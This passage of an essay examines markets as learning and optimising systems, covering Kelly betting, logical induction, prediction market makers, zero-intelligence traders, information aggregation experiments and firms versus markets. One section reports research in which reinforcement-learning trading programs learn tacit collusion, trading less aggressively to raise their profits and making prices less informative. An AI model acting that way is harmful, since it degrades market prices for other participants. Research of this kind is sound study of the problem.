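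Suppose Dana and Eli have $60 each. Dana thinks an event has a probability of 0.8, and Eli thinks 0.4, so a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 60 cents. Dana stakes half her money and buys 50 contracts for $30. Eli stakes a third of his, putting up the other $20 of the $50 the contracts would pay. If the event happens, Dana has $80 and Eli has $40. Their shares of the wealth are now 2/3 and 1/3, so the next time they bet on an event of this kind the price is about 67 cents. If the event doesn't happen, Dana has $30, Eli has $90, and the next price is 50 cents.

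A statistician who began by thinking Dana and Eli equally likely to be right would get the same numbers from Bayes's rule. The rule multiplies the weight on each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The payouts do the same, multiplying Dana's share by 0.8/0.6 and Eli's by 0.4/0.6.

Neither Dana nor Eli has changed their mind. All the learning is in the wealth distribution, which records who has been right. In Wentworth's argument, this distribution was the hidden state that prevents a market from having a utility function. It is hidden here too, because the price doesn't reveal it. If Dana and Eli both put the probability at 0.6, the price would also be 60 cents, but it would stay there whatever happened.

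Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and held fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event with a 50% chance of happening in each trial. The price closely followed the event's frequency so far. After 10 occurrences in 15 trials, wealth was spread across the traders' beliefs almost exactly as Bayes's rule prescribes for someone who started with no idea of the probability.

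They also proved a guarantee that holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Suppose each forecast incurs a penalty of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. If a trader starts with a share *w* of the wealth, the market's total penalty can never exceed hers by more than ln(1/*w*), because her share at any later time is *w* multiplied by e^(*L* − *Lᵢ*), where *L* is the market's total penalty and *Lᵢ* is hers, and that share cannot exceed 1. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total penalty is never more than 4.6 above the best trader's, which is negligible per round after thousands of rounds. The guarantee only compares the market with its best trader, so it means little if none of the traders knows anything.

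Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting by someone who averages her own probability with the market price. When every simulated trader staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept moving with recent outcomes and barely reflected old ones, even though the true probability never changed. Prices can therefore lose evidence that they would retain if traders staked more of the Kelly amount.

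### Logical induction

If a market is only guaranteed to do about as well as its best trader, one way to make it reason well is to include every trading strategy that a computer could carry out in reasonable time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to mathematics.

Ordinary probability theory handles mathematical uncertainty badly. If a claim about a distant digit of π is true, then it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and the theory requires at least as much confidence in the claim as in 1 + 1 = 2. The traditional argument for obeying the theory is that anyone who doesn't is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know it, so only someone who knew all of logic would be safe.

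Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader can exploit the market's prices, and they call a market that meets this requirement a logical inductor. In their market, a contract on each mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner posts prices at which it must buy and sell, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a procedure for placing orders, and it is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. On each day, one can value a trader's holdings in every way that is logically consistent with the theorems proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

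For example, suppose the contract on "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents. A trader who buys one every day risks a limited sum before the proof arrives, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Arbitrage counts as well. Suppose nobody can prove or disprove either of two sentences, but there is a proof that at least one is true. A trader who buys ten contracts on each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10, even though none of the contracts will ever pay out. Predictable errors count too, if a trader can profit from them forever. A limited profit doesn't count, so the prices of a logical inductor can be badly wrong for a long time.

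Many features of good reasoning follow from this one requirement. Each proof describes a trader who would profit without limit if the feature were missing. The price of each sentence must converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem costs $1.

Prices can also become accurate before a proof is available. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, but always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Even if there is no general proof of this, the price on day *n* of the claim that it does so on input *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, long before anyone could check by running it. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A sentence can even refer to its own price, for example by being true exactly when its price that day is below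 80 cents. The prices of such sentences approach 80 cents as the days go by, so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side they will fall.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. One part of it lists all the efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and merges them into a single firm, with exponentially smaller stakes for traders further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, so could the firm. Another part, the market maker, tries one list of prices after another and calculates how the firm would trade at each. It stops when it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains total at most $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

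Such a list always exists, because the algorithm admits only traders whose orders change continuously with prices. If a form of tâtonnement responds to the firm's orders and keeps every price between $0 and $1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only contracts that already cost $1 and sells only contracts that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The market maker finds suitable prices by brute force rather than by following the process step by step, which might go round in circles as in Scarf's economy.

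The market maker is therefore an optimiser by search, since it generates candidate prices and tests them against a criterion. It is also a central procedure with complete access to every trader's strategy, which Hayek thought nobody could have. The traders contribute knowledge in small pieces. One might notice only that a sentence and its double negation have different prices, and profit from that without knowing what the sentence means. Traders who profit gain influence because they can make larger trades later, as Dana did.

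Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. No computable formula gives a time by which the price of each theorem will be close to $1, and the algorithm has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Their result shows that prices reflect good reasoning if no efficient trader can exploit them. A market of people contains only a tiny fraction of the efficient traders, so the result doesn't show that the market's prices reflect good reasoning.

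### Markets as learning algorithms

Some prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, also have a market maker that sets the prices. A popular method, which the economist Robin Hanson invented, uses a simple formula. If traders hold *qᵢ* contracts on outcome *i*, its price is

e^(*qᵢ*/*b*) / Σ*ⱼ* e^(*qⱼ*/*b*),

where a larger *b* makes prices move more slowly. With two outcomes and *b* = 100, both prices start at 50 cents. Someone who gives the first outcome a probability of 0.8 and wants to maximise her expected winnings will buy about 139 contracts, for about $92, which brings the price up to 80 cents. The most the market maker can lose is 100 ln 2, or about $69.

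Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, show that the same formula defines a standard learning algorithm called Weighted Majority. The algorithm divides weight among several experts and reduces an expert's weight exponentially as that expert's losses add up. If each contract represents an expert, and each loss represents a sale of that expert's contract, the prices are the weights. The limit on the market maker's losses then limits how much more the algorithm can lose than the best expert. With *N* experts and losses between 0 and 1, this extra loss after *T* rounds is at most 2√(*T* ln *N*). For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, that is at most about 0.03 per round.

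In a broader family of such markets, the prices are the probabilities *pᵢ* that maximise Σ *pᵢqᵢ* − α(*p*). The first term gives higher prices to outcomes that people have bought more contracts on, and the second, a penalty that the organiser chooses, usually keeps prices from becoming extreme too quickly. These markets maximise an explicit function only because somebody designed them to.

Prices also respond to trades rather than events. A purchase by a fool moves the price as much as the same purchase by an expert. If Dana and then Eli trade with Hanson's market maker, and both have plenty of money and care only about expected winnings, the price goes to 80 cents and then to 40, so the final price matches the belief of whoever traded last. Over a longer period, *Interpreting Prediction Markets* (Rafael Frongillo, Nicolás Della Penna and Mark Reid, 2012) shows that if traders arrive at random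 from a fixed population, prices follow a noisy relative of gradient descent, and that under certain conditions its resting point is the population's competitive equilibrium.

Storkey's machine learning markets have no market maker. The traders are programs that have already formed their beliefs, and he assumes that they reach a competitive equilibrium. He found that the traders' utility functions determine how the market combines their beliefs. Logarithmic utility gives the weighted average. With the utility function −e^(−*x*), where *x* is wealth, the price is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities, which gives 62 cents for Dana and Eli. But traders with this utility function bet the same amount however rich they are, so the market doesn't learn from results. Even if the event happens every time, the price will stay at 62 cents unless Dana or Eli changes their mind.

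Another of Storkey's examples is stronger evidence that a market can reason. Suppose people trade contracts on the four combinations of whether it rains tomorrow and whether a bridge closes. One trader knows nothing and gives each combination a probability of 1/4. An engineer knows that rain and closure tend to occur together. She accepts the market's prices, except that she would triple the weight on "both" and "neither" relative to the other two combinations. A forecaster knows nothing about bridges but would double the weight on the two combinations with rain.

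If all three have the utility function −e^(−*x*), each equilibrium price is proportional to the product of these numbers. The prices are 1/2 for rain and closure together, 1/6 for rain alone, 1/12 for closure alone and 1/4 for neither. A bet on closure therefore costs about 58 cents, compared with 50 without the forecaster. The forecaster has no opinion about the bridge, and the engineer has none about the weather, so the market has drawn a conclusion that neither supplied.

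The number of contracts doubles with each extra yes-or-no question, which is the difficulty that worried Shalizi. Storkey suggests trading contracts on individual questions instead, with traders revising their orders as prices change. But a trader with views on how a large number of questions are related still has to do a calculation that grows exponentially with that number.

*Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (2012) tested markets made up of classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. On every dataset, the markets did better than all the standard methods in the comparison, including a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which did worse than a market made from matching trees. Traders with isoelastic utility, a family in which attitudes to proportional gains and losses don't depend on wealth, generally made better predictions than traders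 with logarithmic utility. Good learning therefore doesn't require the exact Bayesian update that Dana and Eli's market performs.

Each trader in such a market pursues only a local objective. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) points out that interpreting the market as a learning method requires finding the global objective it optimises. The paper finds one for markets whose traders assess bets in particular ways.

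### Whether accurate traders come to dominate

Dana and Eli's market learns because money flows to whoever predicts better. Economists have long argued that markets in general select in a similar way. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that competition selects firms that make profits, whether or not they understand why. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which survive will act as if they were maximising profits, and that speculators who destabilise prices generally lose money. By this reasoning, prices could come to reflect accurate beliefs even if most traders started with poor ones.

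But someone who forecasts well can still lose her money by betting badly. Suppose Fay knows that an event has a probability of 0.6 in each round, while Gus thinks it is 0.5 and bets by the Kelly rule. Fay cares only about her expected wealth, so she stakes everything whenever the price is below 60 cents. If she starts with a tenth of their combined wealth, the price is 55 cents in the first round and, if she wins, about 59 cents in the second. She has a 64% chance of going bankrupt within two rounds, after which the price stays at 50 cents. Kelly bettors eventually dominate anyone whose predictions are no better than theirs, but Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that they may also end up with the wealth of people who predict better.

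In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni showed that traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth in the long run to those with accurate ones. His result assumes that traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on, that they are equally patient, and that markets are complete, which means that people can bet on anything that might happen. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that in complete markets a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Their result doesn't cover Fay, because it assumes that people will do almost anything to avoid ending up with nothing.

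The reasoning is close to Critch and Russell's. In complete markets, the weights that an equilibrium gives to the traders' utilities shift towards whoever predicted better, as they did for the robot dividing the cake. The weight of a trader with accurate beliefs grows exponentially relative to that of a trader who keeps making the same mistake. If the economy's total output stays within fixed limits, the mistaken trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

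This can take a long time. Suppose one trader knows a coin is fair and another thinks heads has a probability of 0.6. The second trader's mistake reduces his weight relative to hers by about 2% per toss on average, so his weight takes around 226 tosses to fall to a hundredth of hers. Patience can also outweigh accuracy. If they toss the coin once a year, and she values next year's consumption at 95% of this year's while he values it at 98%, his patience increases his relative weight by about 3% a year. That is more than his mistake reduces it, so in the long run he ends up with almost everything.

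Blume and Easley also showed that people with accurate beliefs can lose out to people with inaccurate ones in incomplete markets, even when everyone is equally patient. For example, two farmers might be unable to lend to each other or bet on the harvest. Each unit of grain they plant yields 1.44 or 0.81 units, with equal probability. Both want to maximise the sum of the square roots of what they eat each year, weighting each year 90% as much as the year before. One farmer knows the odds, so she replants 89% of her grain. The other thinks that two harvests in three are good, so he replants 98%. His stock grows about 10% a year faster than hers, and after 50 harvests he has about 100 times as much. His mistake makes him richer here, but if they could bet on the harvest, he would lose his lead because of it.

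Real economies don't have a market for everything, so theory doesn't guarantee that accurate beliefs will prevail in them. The market selection argument is most plausible where people bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, learn the results quickly and stake moderate sums.

### When a price is not a belief

Even when accurate traders do well, the price may not be the average of traders' beliefs, as Charles Manski argued in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006). He considered traders who have equal budgets and, like Fay, care only about expected winnings. At a price *m*, those who think the event more likely than *m* bet all their money on it, and those who think it less likely bet all their money against it. A dollar buys 1/*m* contracts on the event or 1/(1 − *m*) contracts against it, so the numbers of contracts on the two sides are equal when the fraction of traders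 who think the event more likely than *m* is *m*.

A price of 60 cents therefore means that 60% of the traders give the event a probability above 0.6. If those traders all put it just above 0.6 and the rest think the event impossible, the average belief is about 0.36. If those traders are all certain the event will happen and the rest put it just below 0.6, the average is about 0.84. The price is compatible with any average in between.

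Storkey says that the price in a market like this is the median belief, weighted by wealth, but he overlooks that a dollar buys more of the cheaper contract. Suppose three traders with a dollar each put the probability of an event at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At the median price of 80 cents, the first trader buys five contracts against the event, while the other two together could buy only two and a half contracts on it. Supply matches demand at 70 cents.

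Manski's traders are unusually reckless. In the same year, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz examined a wider range of attitudes to risk and found that prices are usually close to the average belief. The prices for Dana and Eli, 62 cents with one utility function and 60 with another, fit this finding.

An average belief can still be a poor summary of what traders know. Suppose Dana and Eli both start out thinking an event has an even chance, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 0.8. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, and get a probability of 0.94. But Dana and Eli agree on 0.8, so they have no reason to bet, and the equilibrium price is 80 cents. To get closer to 0.94, they would have to infer each other's evidence from prices or offers. Laboratory experiments have tested whether traders do this.

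Prices can also differ from beliefs when everyone has the same information and agrees about what it means. Suppose a village will have 100 loaves of bread after a good harvest and 50 after a bad one, and everyone thinks the two are equally likely. If the villagers are alike and have logarithmic utility, an extra loaf is worth twice as much to them after a bad harvest, so a contract that pays one loaf after a bad harvest costs twice as much as one that pays a loaf after a good harvest. Holding both contracts guarantees one loaf, so their prices are 2/3 and 1/3 of a loaf. Anyone who read these prices as probabilities would conclude that the villagers expect a bad harvest.

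Dana and Eli's market avoided this problem because their total wealth was $120 whatever happened. A bet on a football match is similar, since the result hardly changes how much people own. But the prices of shares, bonds and insurance mix the probability of an event with how much people will need money if it happens. The village's prices would be the same if everyone thought a bad harvest had a probability of 2/3 and expected the same number of loaves either way, so we can't separate the probability from the need using prices alone.

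The mixture is often more useful than the probability alone. A villager deciding whether to store bread needs to know how likely a bad harvest is and what a loaf will be worth after one, and the price of 2/3 reflects both. It serves the same purpose as the multipliers in Alice and Bob's shop.

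## Whether the search happens in the market or in its participants

Whether a price is a belief or a multiplier, some process had to find it. The rules of exchange might find it by sorting people's offers. The traders might find it by thinking and gathering information. Or selection might find it, as money passes from people who trade badly to people who trade well.

Experiments can separate these explanations. If a market's performance comes from its rules, it should still perform well when stupid traders replace clever ones, and should get worse when the rules change and the traders stay the same. If it comes from the traders, their intelligence should matter more than the rules. If it comes from selection, the market should improve as money changes hands, even when no individual learns anything, and should stop improving if the experimenter restores everyone's money each evening.

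### Traders who bid at random

The best-known experiment of this kind replaced the traders with random numbers. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls how he and Dan Gode came to run it. After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on trading programs, he started a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve people, mostly his students, traded an unnamed good in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and they trade whenever a bid meets an ask. Sellers knew only their own costs, and buyers knew only what the good was worth to them. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86. Prices soon settled in the low eighties, although no trader knew either curve.

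The students then wrote programs to trade for them. Prices started near $100 and moved into the predicted range, but fluctuated more. When the students asked for a program to compete against, Gode and Sunder wrote one line of code. A seller's program offered to sell at a random price between her cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random price between zero and his value. When twelve copies of this program traded with one another, prices were even more erratic but still came close to equilibrium. The market captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, about the same as with human traders. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They published the result in 1993 and called their programs "zero-intelligence" traders.

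A smaller example shows how rules can achieve this. One buyer values a painting at $100, and each of a large crowd values it at $50. Everyone makes one random bid between zero and the value they place on the painting, and the owner, who has no use for it, must sell to the highest bidder. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost $50, so the first buyer wins only when she bids more than that, which happens half the time. The winner therefore values the painting at $75 on average.

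That is the worst case. If the crowd valued the painting at $90, the first buyer would win only one time in ten, but little would be lost when she didn't, and the average would be $91. If the crowd valued it at $10, she would win nine times in ten, and the average would again be $91. An owner who picked a bidder by lottery would nearly always pick someone from the crowd, so the average would be close to the crowd's valuation, whether that was $50, $90 or $10. Selling to whoever bids first is no better than a lottery, since the bids arrive in random order.

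Sunder reports the same worst case of 75% for this kind of auction, and about 80% for a double auction. The double auction does better because someone from the crowd can buy only if the seller's random ask is also low enough. Repeated attempts also help. If a buyer with a value of $100 and a seller with no costs each name a random price up to $100, they have a 50% chance of trading on the first attempt and a 97% chance of having traded after five.

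In the painting auction, bidders generate candidates without thinking, and a rule picks one by a built-in criterion. This nearly fits the definition of an optimiser by search, but the auction searches only among bids for a single painting. A double auction doesn't compare different ways of allocating all the goods. Its total is high because many small selections add up.

The result carries over to people who swap goods. Alice and Bob would reach an efficient division even if they proposed exchanges of peppers and mushrooms at random, as long as they accepted only exchanges that left neither worse off. Linked markets also work with random traders, according to Sunder, but they lose efficiency if traders keep stocks of goods between one market and the next.

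### What a random bid contains

Gode and Sunder's programs never traded at a loss, and their market did not work well without that restriction. In 1993 they described the restriction as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it. An organiser can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but can't stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what that is. To enforce the restriction, the organiser would have to interrogate buyers, search them, and confiscate any cash beyond the value of what they came to buy. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the restriction describes how traders behave, and that the experiment therefore shows how much that behaviour matters.

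They are right about where the restriction comes from, and Sunder later comes close to agreeing when he describes the programs' behaviour as a weak pursuit of self-interest. The restriction also carries all the private information into the market. If everyone in the painting auction could bid up to $200, the first buyer's bids would look like everybody else's, and selling to the highest bidder would amount to choosing a buyer at random. So the traders supply the knowledge of what things are worth, and the rules sort it. Still, the traders need to contribute remarkably little, since they don't have to maximise anything, remember anything or know anything about one another.

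This applies to who ends up with the goods, but not to prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random programs, 1.70 with people and 1.74 with programs that learned a little. The learning programs used recent bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely others were to accept a given price, then chose the price with the highest expected profit. With random programs, prices tend to move toward equilibrium during a period because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early and leave. But when the next period starts, the prices are as scattered as before.

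Random traders can also get the average price wrong. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that this happens when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the error is predictable. Suppose five buyers each value a good at $100, and ten sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of $50. The competitive price is $50, because at any higher price all ten sellers would want to sell. Random programs never trade below $50 and usually trade above it, so their average price is too high. If they keep trying, all five buyers will still get the good and the market will capture every possible gain. Human sellers who had found no buyer would start to undercut the others, which requires them to notice that they have failed to sell. Cliff and Bruten's own programs learn in an elementary way, and their prices come much closer to those of human traders.

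The error matters if anyone uses the price to make plans. At an average price of $75, someone who could make the good for $60 would think it worth starting production, although five sellers who could make it for $50 already have no buyers. So traders have to learn for prices to reflect the derivatives described earlier, even when the goods would reach the right people without any learning.

Random trading may still explain some features of real markets. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) used London Stock Exchange data to test a model in which buy and sell orders arrive at random. The model relates the rate at which orders arrive to the statistical properties of prices, but it doesn't address whether a share's price accurately reflects the company's value.

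### Working out what other traders know

The traders in these experiments knew what the good was worth to them. In a stock market, each trader may know only part of what determines a share's value. Dana and Eli each had evidence the other lacked, and could have improved on their shared 80% only by inferring that evidence from each other's offers. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested whether people make such inferences.

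In one of their markets, 12 people traded certificates that paid 50, 240 or 490 francs, an experimental currency, at the end of each period. A random draw decided which, and each amount was equally likely. Nobody saw the draw, but the experimenters told half the traders that one of the wrong amounts was wrong, and the other half that the other was. The two clues together gave the answer. Different assumptions about the traders' thinking lead to different prices:

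| True payment | Price if traders work out each other's clues | Price if each relies on the average payment given their own clue | Price if each pays only what their own clue guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | 490 | 365 | 240 |

Suppose the true payment is 50. Traders who know it isn't 240 expect the certificate to pay 270 on average, and those who know it isn't 490 expect 145. Anyone who knew it wasn't 50 would value the certificate at 365 and bid more than 270. Nobody does, so the payment must be 50. The auction's rules make the bids public, but the traders have to draw this conclusion themselves.

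Plott and Sunder ran 11 markets and reported that prices reflected the pooled clues when a single certificate paid everyone the same, and also when there were three certificates, each of which paid out in only one of the three cases. Prices didn't reflect the pooled clues when a single certificate paid people different amounts. In one such market, it paid some people 230 francs in the first case and 60 in the third, and paid others 70 and 300.

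In a working-paper version of the study, Plott and Sunder (1983) suspected that traders need to be able to tell why others act as they do. If a certificate pays people different amounts, a high bid may mean that the bidder has good news, or only that the certificate pays her more than it pays others. With three certificates, a trader eager to sell the one that pays only in the second case has probably learned that the second case didn't happen.

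Plott and Sunder's favourable results came from five markets, each run once. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, ran each of these markets four times, with 144 students in all. They registered their plan in advance and kept to the original procedures, even running the auctions by hand, but didn't find the same strong evidence that prices pool information. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2019, revised 2020), their fuller account, describes the replication as largely a failure and concludes that pooling is very unlikely to describe prices better than a model in which traders use only their own clues. When the team then combined features of the original designs in a new way, prices did reflect the pooled clues.

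People are therefore much worse at this kind of inference than at getting goods to whoever values them most, even though both experiments used double auctions. The auction rules can allocate goods using what traders already know, but they don't reliably make up for inferences that traders fail to draw. However, Sunder mentions that he and Karim Jamal found that double auctions for assets of uncertain value reached the same equilibrium whether traders updated their beliefs by Bayes's rule or used biased rules of thumb. Perhaps the inference needn't be very good in some settings, as long as traders respond to what they see.

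These experiments also excluded selection. Each trader's cash and certificates were reset every period, so a trader who misread the bids had just as much influence in the next one. In a real market she would have lost money and had less influence afterwards. The failures show how well people infer one another's information within a few hours, but a market in which gains and losses carried over for years might do better.

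### Paying for information

The traders in the laboratory got their clues for free, but in real markets someone has to pay for information such as satellite photographs of the wheat harvest. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked why anyone would pay for information if prices already fully reflected it, since people could then learn it by looking at the price.

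In their model, a risky asset has the return *u* = θ + ε. A trader can pay *c* to learn θ in advance, but nobody can know ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price, although they understand how prices and returns are related. The price rises when the informed traders have good news, because they buy more. But it also rises when the asset's supply happens to be low, and traders who haven't paid can't tell which has happened.

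All traders have the same aversion to risk, *a*, which means that they maximise the expected value of −e^(−*aW*), where *W* is final wealth. Grossman and Stiglitz show that a trader is indifferent between paying and not paying when

√(Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | θ)) = e^(*ac*).

The numerator is the variance in the return that remains for someone who has seen only the price, and the denominator is the variance that remains for someone who knows θ. If *ac* is 0.1, the square root must be about 1.105, so the uninformed must face about 22% more variance than the informed. If the difference were smaller, some of the informed would stop paying to learn θ, and the price would become less revealing. If it were larger, some of the uninformed would start paying.

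Suppose that θ and ε each have a variance of 1. A trader who learned nothing would face a variance of 2, and one who knew θ would face 1. In equilibrium, a trader who sees only the price faces 1.22, so the price removes 78% of the uncertainty that knowing θ would remove. The size of random changes in supply doesn't affect this figure. If the typical size of those changes doubles, twice as many traders pay to learn θ, and the price reveals as much as before, unless there are too few traders for the number to double.

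Without random changes in supply, the market has no equilibrium. If some traders paid to find out θ, everyone could infer it from the price, and each of those paying would do better to stop. If nobody paid, the price would carry no information about θ, and paying would be worthwhile because uninformed traders would face twice as much variance as an informed one.

Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for utility functions and probability distributions of the kind used here, though the reasoning seems to apply more widely. They also assumed that uninformed traders are very good at reading prices, but most of the students in Corgnet and colleagues' experiment were not. When other traders are slow to learn from the price, those who paid for information keep their advantage longer, so research can be profitable even if supply is steady.

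Adding markets can make the problem worse. Grossman and Stiglitz consider a second security that pays out only if the return on the asset is above average. Uninformed traders could then usually work out θ from the two prices. If there were a security for every possible state, the market would again have no equilibrium. Plott and Sunder reported that a full set of certificates helped prices to pool the traders' clues, but those traders had paid nothing for their clues. A full set of securities may therefore spread information best but also give people the least reason to gather it.

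### Programs that learn to trade

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that each trader is too small to affect the price. A large trader knows that her buying will push the price up, and she can reveal less of her information by buying less. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji report in a 2025 working paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, that programs can learn to do this together. They simulated a market in which the informed speculators were reinforcement learners, programs that try out actions and repeat those that bring high rewards. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would. This raised their profits and made prices less informative.

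Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every share they buy raises the price by $1. If each maximises her own profit given what the other buys, they buy three and a third shares each, and the price rises by $6.67. If both hold back and buy two and a half shares, the price rises by only $5, and each makes $12.50 instead of $11.11. The price then reflects half of what they know instead of two thirds.

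Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways the programs come to hold back. In one, they learn to treat an unusual price as a sign that somebody has traded too much, and respond with a spell of aggressive trading that makes cheating unprofitable. In the other, a program tries trading aggressively, loses money through bad luck, and rarely tries it again. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade too cautiously and profit from it. So a trader's search for her own profit can make the price worse, whereas Gode and Sunder's programs found a good allocation without searching.

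Researchers can also use language models to change the traders while keeping the rules. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira put them in a simulated stock market and told them to act in roles such as value investor and market maker. They followed their instructions, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues used a type of market where human traders are known to create bubbles. The language models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value. Since the rules were the same, the difference must come from the traders. Traders that run on the same model may also share its mistakes, in which case adding more of them contributes little new information.

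### Firms that plan and markets that select

Most participants in a modern economy's markets are organisations, not individuals like Alice and Bob. Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations, where managers tell them what to do. Ronald Coase had asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. He answered that using a market is costly, because people have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm grows until arranging one more task internally would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

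Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* builds on this, calling a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine" because it compares offers that somebody else had to think of. A company can hire a contractor to clean its offices, but the contractor still has to decide who cleans which floor and when, and does so without holding an auction among the cleaners. Large firms now plan on a scale that people once thought only markets could manage. Ride-hailing companies forecast demand and direct drivers to meet it, and data centre operators use optimisation programs to assign jobs to machines.

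Gwern sees this as optimisation on two levels. Inside a firm, people and programs plan quickly and learn from small amounts of data, but they may pursue the wrong goal, such as a sales target that no longer has much to do with profit. The outer level is the threat of bankruptcy, which responds slowly and wastefully to what the firm actually achieves. It offers no guidance on how to run a business, but it limits how long a firm can persist in its mistakes.

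Bankruptcy conveys very little information, because it doesn't show which of a firm's many decisions was at fault. If one firm in ten fails each year, learning whether a particular firm survived the year provides less than half a bit on average. A manager who sees the price of tin rise learns something far more specific.

Selection also works poorly without copying. Evolution needs organisms that vary, survive at different rates and pass on their characteristics. Gwern argues that firms do the first two but are bad at the third, because nobody knows how to reproduce whatever makes a particular firm good. Suppose 8% of well-run firms and 12% of badly run firms fail each year, and new firms replace them. If half of the new firms are well run, regardless of which firms failed, the proportion of well-run firms will settle at 60%. If new firms instead resemble the survivors, a proportion that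 starts at half will reach about 90% after 50 years and keep rising. Real economies are probably somewhere in between, since some business methods are easy to copy. Gwern points out that large differences in efficiency between firms persist, which is hard to explain if the best ones reproduce themselves.

This problem is smaller in betting markets. When Dana's forecasts made her richer, she could place larger bets without hiring or training anyone, so selection gave more influence to the judgement that had earned the money. A firm that doubles in size has to find new managers and may lose what made it successful. Selection should therefore improve forecasts in financial markets more than it improves management, but only under the conditions on survival described earlier.

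Whether selection counts as search by the market depends on what one thinks the market is searching for. Entrepreneurs start a variety of firms, and those that can't pay their debts have to close. This generates candidates and rejects some by a definite criterion, so one can reasonably say that the market searches among firms, as an auction searches among bids. But the criterion applies to each firm separately. To be an optimiser by search in its own right, the market would have to compare different allocations of the economy's resources, and neither bankruptcy nor the rules of an auction does that.

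The market also tests a business plan only when people carry it out, so they spend money and years of work on a bad plan before bankruptcy exposes it. A chess program, by contrast, can reject a bad move without playing it. Investors often turn down bad plans before anyone tries them, but in that case the investors have done the search.

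## How far real prices are inexploitable

Investors look for mistakes in prices because correcting them is usually profitable. When it isn't, a mistake can last for years, even if everyone in the business knows about it. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes between efficient prices, inexploitable prices and adequate systems.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

A price is efficient relative to a person if she can't predict how much it will change on average. Suppose she thinks a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying the same. The average change is zero, so she has nothing to gain by trading. The same price isn't efficient relative to a director who knows bad news is coming.

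Yudkowsky compares an ordinary investor to someone who asks a superintelligent AI how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun. The answer won't be exactly right, but she can't tell whether it is too high or too low. If she thinks of a reason the AI might have guessed too low, the AI has already allowed for it. Similarly, an efficient price can turn out to be badly wrong, but she couldn't have predicted in which direction.

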